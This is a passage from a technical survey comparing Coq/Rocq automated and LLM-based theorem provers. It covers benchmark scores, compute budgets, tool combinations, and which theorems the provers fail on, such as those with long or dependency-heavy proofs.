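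AutoRocq's lead over COPRA also depends on which obligations are counted. *ProofCoder* uses the 200 with the most terms and repeats the original scores for them. On these, COPRA proved 71 and AutoRocq 70. AutoRocq's lead comes entirely from the other 441, of which it proved 128 and COPRA 108.

The Linux set is too small to rank the best tools. AutoRocq leads PALM by only two lemmas. Its lead over Proverbot9001, 12 to 2, is unlikely to be due to chance.

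The ProofCoder study also ran AutoRocq with newer models and the same limits per obligation as its own agent: 200,000 tokens of new text, 5 million tokens including repeated input, and 30 minutes.

| Model | Test set | AutoRocq | ProofCoder, one tactic at a time | ProofCoder, whole proofs |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 200 C obligations | 86 | 111 | 113 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 200 C obligations | 94 | 119 | 120 |
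| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 Linux lemmas | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 80 Linux lemmas | 38 | 46 | 48 |

On the C obligations, at least one version of ProofCoder proved every lemma that AutoRocq proved, so where their results differ, it is almost always ProofCoder that proved the lemma. This is strong evidence that ProofCoder is better on this set. On the Linux lemmas with Claude Sonnet 4.5, however, the differences are only two and five lemmas out of 80.

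A newer model and a different agent brought gains of similar size. AutoRocq proved 24 more C obligations with GPT-6 Sol than with GPT-4.1, and ProofCoder proved up to 26 more than AutoRocq with GPT-6 Sol. The newer model may not be the only cause of the first gain, because the rerun also let AutoRocq undo earlier tactics, unlike the original experiment.

### Unequal budgets

Tools tested on the same theorems often get different amounts of computation. In Thompson and colleagues' test, Rango had a graphics card as well as a processor, while Tactician and Proverbot9001 ran on a single processor because they don't use a graphics card. Rango and Tactician could run for ten minutes, while Proverbot9001 stopped at a depth limit, usually sooner. In Tu and colleagues' test, Rango had a more powerful graphics card and proved slightly more of the library lemmas. The card may explain the difference,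 but Rango's random sampling could also produce one of that size.

PALM had a different disadvantage in the AutoRocq study: it ran under Coq 8.12, where several library lemmas do not work, while the other tools ran under 8.18. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that PALM's score may not reflect its full ability.

Tokens are also hard to compare across models, because Rango's model is much smaller than GPT-4 and uses far less computation per token. Kasibatla and colleagues therefore equalized tokens for PALM but not for Rango. Token counts also omit the computation done by other programs, such as CoqHammer, which PALM can call many times in each of its fifteen runs.

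Which of two tools proves more theorems can change with the model and the limits. On the coq-wigderson sample, Cobblestone proved 38 theorems and PALM proved 30 when both used GPT-4 and similar numbers of tokens. *Planning to Hammer* reports 39 for PALM and 35 for Cobblestone on the same sample, with GPT-5.2 and ten minutes for each theorem. The sample has only 100 theorems, so chance could have produced either lead.

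Some differences remain even when the weaker tool has the larger budget. Zhou and colleagues gave Cobblestone 90 minutes per theorem and their own agent, RAIN, 30 minutes, using the same DeepSeek model for both. On the 71 PnVRocqLib theorems that Cobblestone could start, it proved 38 and RAIN proved 68. They also compared PALM, with 40 attempts per theorem, to RAIN, with one, on 93 CoqStoq theorems. PALM proved 61 and RAIN proved 84. Even if PALM proved all nine theorems that RAIN missed, RAIN would have proved 32 that PALM missed, a split far too uneven to be due to chance.

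However, an agent can use a very large number of tokens in a single attempt. RAIN used an average of 3.05 million tokens per CoqStoq theorem, though the median was only 403,000. Sun and colleagues limited ReCent-Prover to 25 search steps per theorem. According to Zhou and colleagues, it used about 66,700 tokens on average and proved 138 of 200 CoqStoq theorems with the o4-mini model. RAIN proved 91 of 100 from a separate random sample. Sampling error alone can't explain the gap, but it reflects differences in models and large differences in token use as well as differences in method. ReCent-Prover's token count also excludes the tokens used to prepare its retrieval database.

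Sample size matters less when comparing recent agents with older provers. A result of 91 out of 100 implies a success rate between about 84 and 95 percent on the whole benchmark, compared with Rango's 32 percent. Sample size matters a great deal when comparing the agents with each other. With GPT-5.4, Codex and RAIN are only one theorem apart after ten attempts at each theorem. The repeated attempts reduce the variation between runs, but the result still depends on the same 100 theorems.

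### What combinations of tools add

A developer can also run several provers and keep any proof they find. Rango and Tactician together proved 3,866 CoqStoq theorems, or 37.2 percent. Tactician proved 541 that Rango missed, although Rango was the stronger tool in nearly every project. Rango and Proverbot9001 together proved 3,724. On the smaller Graph2Tac set, Rango and Graph2Tac together proved 319 theorems, 43 more than Rango alone.

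Kasibatla and colleagues measure one tool's added value over another as the number of theorems that only the first proves, divided by the total that the second proves. Cobblestone's added value over PALM's fifteen runs is 47/158, or 30 percent. PALM's added value over Cobblestone is 32/173, or 18 percent. Because each tool can prove many theorems that the other misses, a high added value does not show that a tool is better overall.

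Part of any combined score comes from making more attempts. PALM proved another 69 of the 400 theorems in fourteen runs after its first, using the same method. Similarly, running Rango and Tactician for ten minutes each takes twenty minutes in total. Measuring how much the difference in methods contributes would require comparing the pair with twenty minutes of Rango alone.

The benefit of combining tools also depends on the theorems. Of the library lemmas, 140 were proved only by AutoRocq, 78 only by PALM, 38 only by Rango and 19 only by COPRA. On the C obligations, AutoRocq proved 198 and the five baselines together proved 189, only 19 of which AutoRocq missed.

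### The scores side by side

The final table lists the main results. Scores are comparable only within one test set, allowing for differences in budget. Aria, which proved every lemma that Kan and colleagues gave it, appears only for RegLang, the test set it shares with Rango.

| Test set | Theorems | System | Budget per theorem | Score |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|
| CompCert | 6,091 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 32.5% |
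| CompCert | 6,091 | Tactician | 10 minutes, one processor | 23.4% |
| CompCert | 6,091 | Proverbot9001 | Depth limit, one processor | 21.5% |
| CoqStoq benchmark | 10,396 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 32.0% |
| CoqStoq benchmark | 10,396 | Tactician | 10 minutes, one processor | 24.8% |
| CoqStoq benchmark | 10,396 | Proverbot9001 | Depth limit, one processor | 19.3% |
| Post-cutoff projects | 1,171 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 30.1% |
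| Post-cutoff projects | 1,171 | Tactician | 10 minutes, one processor | 28.3% |
| Post-cutoff projects | 1,171 | Proverbot9001 | Depth limit, one processor | 18.5% |
| PolTac, Zfc and DBLib | 496 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 55.6% |
| PolTac, Zfc and DBLib | 496 | Graph2Tac | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 53.4% |
| RegLang | 318 | Aria | Up to 30 rounds | 100% |
| RegLang | 318 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 13.2% |
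| Cobblestone's four samples | 400 | Cobblestone | Up to 20 scripts from GPT-4 | 43.3% |
| Cobblestone's four samples | 400 | PALM | Fifteen runs with GPT-4 | 39.5% |
| Cobblestone's four samples | 400 | PALM | One run with GPT-4 | 22.3% |
| Library lemmas | 1,717 | AutoRocq | Preset limits, GPT-4.1 | 48.0% |
| Library lemmas | 1,717 | Rango | 10 minutes, with graphics card | 41.6% |
| C program obligations | 641 | AutoRocq | Preset limits, GPT-4.1 | 30.9% |
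| C program obligations | 641 | COPRA | 10 minutes, GPT-4.1 | 27.9% |
| Linux lemmas | 60 | AutoRocq | Preset limits, GPT-4.1 | 20.0% |
| Linux lemmas | 60 | PALM | Run to completion, GPT-4.1 | 16.7% |
| C obligations with the most terms | 200 | ProofCoder, whole proofs | 200,000 new tokens, GPT-6 Sol | 60.0% |
| C obligations with the most terms | 200 | AutoRocq | 200,000 new tokens, GPT-6 Sol | 47.0% |
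| PnVRocqLib sample | 71 | RAIN | 30 minutes, DeepSeek | 95.8% |
| PnVRocqLib sample | 71 | Cobblestone | 90 minutes, DeepSeek | 53.5% |
| CoqStoq sample | 93 | RAIN | One attempt, DeepSeek | 90.3% |
| CoqStoq sample | 93 | PALM | 40 attempts, DeepSeek | 65.6% |
| CoqStoq sample | 100 | Codex | 30 minutes, GPT-5.4, average of ten attempts | 94.7% |
| CoqStoq sample | 100 | RAIN | 30 minutes, GPT-5.4, average of ten attempts | 92.7% |

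## Which theorems the provers succeed and fail on

The length of the human proof is the best predictor of success that Thompson and colleagues found. For Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001, the share of theorems proved falls sharply as human proofs get longer. The 1,252 theorems that all three tools proved, out of 10,396 in the CoqStoq benchmark, have human proofs that average 4.0 tactics, with a median of 3. Human proofs in the whole benchmark average 15.7 steps. The two averages may count bullets and similar commands differently, but this probably explains only a small part of the gap.

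### Proof length in Verdi and hs-to-coq

Bayazıt and colleagues found the same decline with much larger models. They took theorems from two projects, hs-to-coq and Verdi. The hs-to-coq theorems are about Haskell's base library, whose programs are ordinary functions, while Verdi describes distributed systems with rules for how a network can move from one state to the next. All the models except GPT-4o mini did well on theorems with short human proofs, and their success rates fell as the proofs grew longer. They still proved a few theorems whose human proofs have more than 20 tactics.

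The best model proved 52 percent of the hs-to-coq theorems but 31 percent of those in Verdi. Proof length may explain part of this difference, since 77 percent of the human proofs in hs-to-coq have fewer than ten tactics, compared with 56 percent in Verdi.

The table shows the percentage-point gain in Verdi from giving a model the preceding lines of the file in addition to the statements used in the human proof and the related notations.

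| Tactics in human proof | Share of Verdi theorems | GPT-4o | o4-mini | DeepSeek Prover V2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–4 | 23% | 9.9 | 10.6 | 3.8 |
| 5–9 | 33% | 11.4 | 6.8 | 15.1 |
| 10–14 | 11% | 7.8 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 15–19 | 7% | 11.9 | 11.9 | 9.5 |
| 20–24 | 7% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 14.6 |
| 25 or more | 19% | 5.5 | 2.8 | 3.7 |

Nearby text helped with proofs of up to 24 tactics, but much less with longer ones. A neighboring proof can supply a pattern to copy, and a long proof probably needs more than one pattern. In hs-to-coq, the effect on proofs of 15 tactics or more varied between models, but each change amounted to only one or two theorems.

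### Long human proofs of easy theorems

A theorem with a long human proof can also have a short one. One Verdi lemma states that a node that is not yet initialized cannot have failed. The human proof takes 29 tactics and includes an induction. OpenAI's o4-mini proved the lemma in four basic tactics by applying the previous lemma in the file, which states the contrapositive, that every failed node has been initialized. The human proof does not use that previous lemma. CoqHammer also finds the short proof, so this theorem was easy for automatic tools.

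CoqHammer cannot prove another of the study's examples, a theorem from hs-to-coq. The theorem states that if the equality tests for two types agree with Coq's own equality, then so does the test for pairs of those types. The human proof splits on whether each test returns true or false, then has to convert each result into a statement about equality. DeepSeek R1 instead split on `Eq_eq`, an available fact that connects the test to equality, so it got the test's result and the matching statement about equality in one step. This technique appeared only once earlier in the file.

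The models also failed on some simple theorems. One hs-to-coq lemma states that two nonempty lists are equal if their first elements and their remainders are equal. Its human proof just unfolds three definitions and simplifies. GPT-4o mini's script failed at the first `unfold`, then repeated the same `rewrite` over and over. Bayazıt and colleagues saw such repetition in both projects and with different models. They suggest that the low temperature, which makes a model favor its most likely output, may be a cause, but did not test this. They also did not analyze the errors Coq reported, so the study does not show how common each kind of mistake was.

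### Files with many dependencies

Rango, Tactician and Proverbot9001 all did worse on theorems in files that import a hundred or more other Coq files, directly or indirectly. Thompson and colleagues found that the number of imported files was a weaker predictor than proof length. Importing more files gives a prover more lemmas to select from and more definitions to handle. But files with many imports may also contain longer proofs, and the study does not separate the two effects.

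Rango proved CompCert's theorem `swap_cmpu_bool`, which has 300 dependencies, using a lemma retrieved from another file. Rango's script first splits the proof into cases, one for every combination of the kinds of value that CompCert allows, such as integers and pointers. Simplification then closes every case except the one where both values are integers, and the retrieved lemma states the same fact for integers. The proof therefore needs only one fact from the theorem's many dependencies, and that fact has a recognizable name. Thompson and colleagues suspect that retrieval is why Rango still outperforms the other two tools in files with many dependencies.

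### Software against mathematics

In the CoqGym sample, Cobblestone proved 22 of 36 theorems from mathematical projects (61.1 percent) but only 26 of 64 from software projects (40.6 percent). If the type of project had no effect, a gap this large would occur roughly one time in twenty. Across all four of Kasibatla and colleagues' samples, Cobblestone proved 46.2 percent of the mathematics theorems and 39.0 percent of the software theorems, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

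Rango proved 32.5 percent of CompCert's theorems but only 15.8 percent of those in the four-color project, so its results do not show a general advantage for mathematics either. Differences between individual projects, such as proof length, seem to matter more than whether a project is about software.

### What stopped Cobblestone

Cobblestone's successful proofs have between 1 and 24 tactics, and those with more than one average 8.3. Proofs that divide the goal usually do so within the first two tactics, most often with `split` (41 percent) or `induction` (36 percent). CoqHammer cannot perform induction, so the language model supplied an essential step in many of these proofs.

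Even with hints from the human proofs, Cobblestone failed on 87 theorems in the CoqGym and coq-wigderson samples. Kasibatla and colleagues examined 14 of these, chosen at random, and found that five have human proofs of 20 or more tactics. The other nine have shorter proofs, so length cannot be the only obstacle.

Cobblestone failed on a lemma about vote replies in verdi-raft, a verified system that keeps copies of data consistent across several servers. The human proof uses tactics such as `unfold` and `apply`, which all advance the proof without splitting the goal. Cobblestone therefore had no smaller problems to work on, and GPT-4 had to write a script that was entirely correct or close enough for CoqHammer to complete. A tool that can resume from any intermediate proof state does not have this weakness.

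### The FSCQ file system

FSCQ is a file system with a Coq proof that it keeps data safe if the computer crashes, even during recovery from an earlier crash. *Can Large Language Models Verify System Software?* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how many of FSCQ's theorems general-purpose models could prove. In a best-first search, the model suggested up to eight tactics at a time, with at most 128 model calls per theorem. Its input contained definitions and theorem statements from the current file and the files it imports. In some runs, the input also included the human proofs of a randomly chosen half of the theorems, and the study tested the models only on the other half.

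With these example proofs, GPT-4o proved 38 percent of the theorems in its sample. It proved 57 percent of those whose human proofs are shorter than 64 tokens, which make up about 60 percent of FSCQ. If the sample has the same mix of lengths, these figures give the approximate success rate *r* on the longer proofs:

0.60 × 57 + 0.40 × r = 38, so r ≈ 10 percent.

None of the models proved a theorem whose human proof exceeds 512 tokens.

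Qin and colleagues also divided the theorems by subject. With example proofs, the best results on lemmas about Crash Hoare Logic, FSCQ's own system for reasoning about crashes, exceeded 50 percent, so a specialized logic need not be an obstacle if the model can see examples of its use. The models did worse than the researchers expected on lemmas about the file system itself, probably because these depend on more theorems and custom tactics. In verdi-raft, however, Cobblestone with hints proved one theorem using only standard tactics, although the human proof relies on custom ones.

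Most FSCQ searches failed because no partial proof was left to extend. Few ran out of model calls, so more calls would have helped little unless the model suggested better tactics. Too much context was part of the problem. When the researchers handwrote prompts with only the essential definitions, the models found very short proofs of some theorems they had previously failed to prove. Similarly, Gemini 1.5 Pro did no better with an input limit of one million tokens than with 128,000.

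FSCQ was public before the test, so the models may have seen its proofs in training, but they did not copy them word for word. The generated proofs had an average similarity to the human ones of less than 0.6, where 1 means identical text, and none exceeded 0.683.

### Lemmas proved and labor saved

A success rate counts every lemma equally, whether its proof took a person five minutes or a week. Automatic provers do best on short proofs, so the rate can greatly overstate the labor they save. The invented example below shows this for a project with 100 lemmas, where the hours are what an engineer would need to prove them by hand.

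| Lemmas | Number | Hours each | Total hours | Proved by the tool | Hours saved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short | 60 | 0.25 | 15 | 48 | 12 |
| Medium | 30 | 2 | 60 | 9 | 18 |
| Long | 10 | 20 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 100 | | 275 | 57 | 30 |

The tool proves 57 percent of the lemmas but saves only 11 percent of the hours. Proving one long lemma would raise its success rate by one percentage point and the share of hours saved by seven. The 11 percent figure is too high, because the calculation assumes that the tool proves lemmas of average difficulty in each group, when it would probably prove the easier ones. The calculation also ignores the time an engineer spends running the tool and waiting for attempts that fail.

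The numbers are invented, but real projects also have many short proofs and a few long ones. In Verdi, 19 percent of the human proofs have 25 or more tactics. These long proofs would contain more than a third of all the tactics even if each had exactly 25 and every other proof were as long as its group in the earlier table allows. Their true share is probably much higher.

The number of tactics in a proof is only a rough measure of the work it took. Finding the right induction for a five-line proof may take days, while a long proof may consist of similar cases that need little thought. A person may also write a long proof when a short one would work, as with the Verdi lemma about failed nodes. Some proofs are short only because somebody worked out a useful lemma first.

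### What coding agents have changed

The coding agents of 2026 can write much longer proofs than the earlier tools could. Aria proved every Iris lemma it attempted, including some for which it wrote more than two hundred lines, and Claude Code wrote thousands of lines of proof for CertiCoq under supervision. Long proofs are still harder. On CoqStoq, RAIN's success rate was about half as high for theorems whose human proofs had more than thirty steps, though the sample included only 11 of them.

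Aria's results on Iris also suggest that specialized tactics are less of a barrier than before. Agents can make progress on a goal even before it splits. Provers may also no longer have a lower success rate on software than on mathematics, since the only theorems that RAIN failed to prove in one CoqStoq run were mathematical.

It is less clear whether having many dependencies still lowers the success rate. Iris and CompCert are large projects, but the agents' overall scores do not show how results change with the number of imported files. For CertiCoq, there was a related proof to follow, so it is also unclear how well the agents would handle long proofs from a new compiler without one.

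How much labor an agent saves is also unknown. To measure it, engineers would have to work on comparable unfinished projects with and without an agent and record all their hours, including time spent stating lemmas, guiding the agent and checking that it has proved the right theorem.
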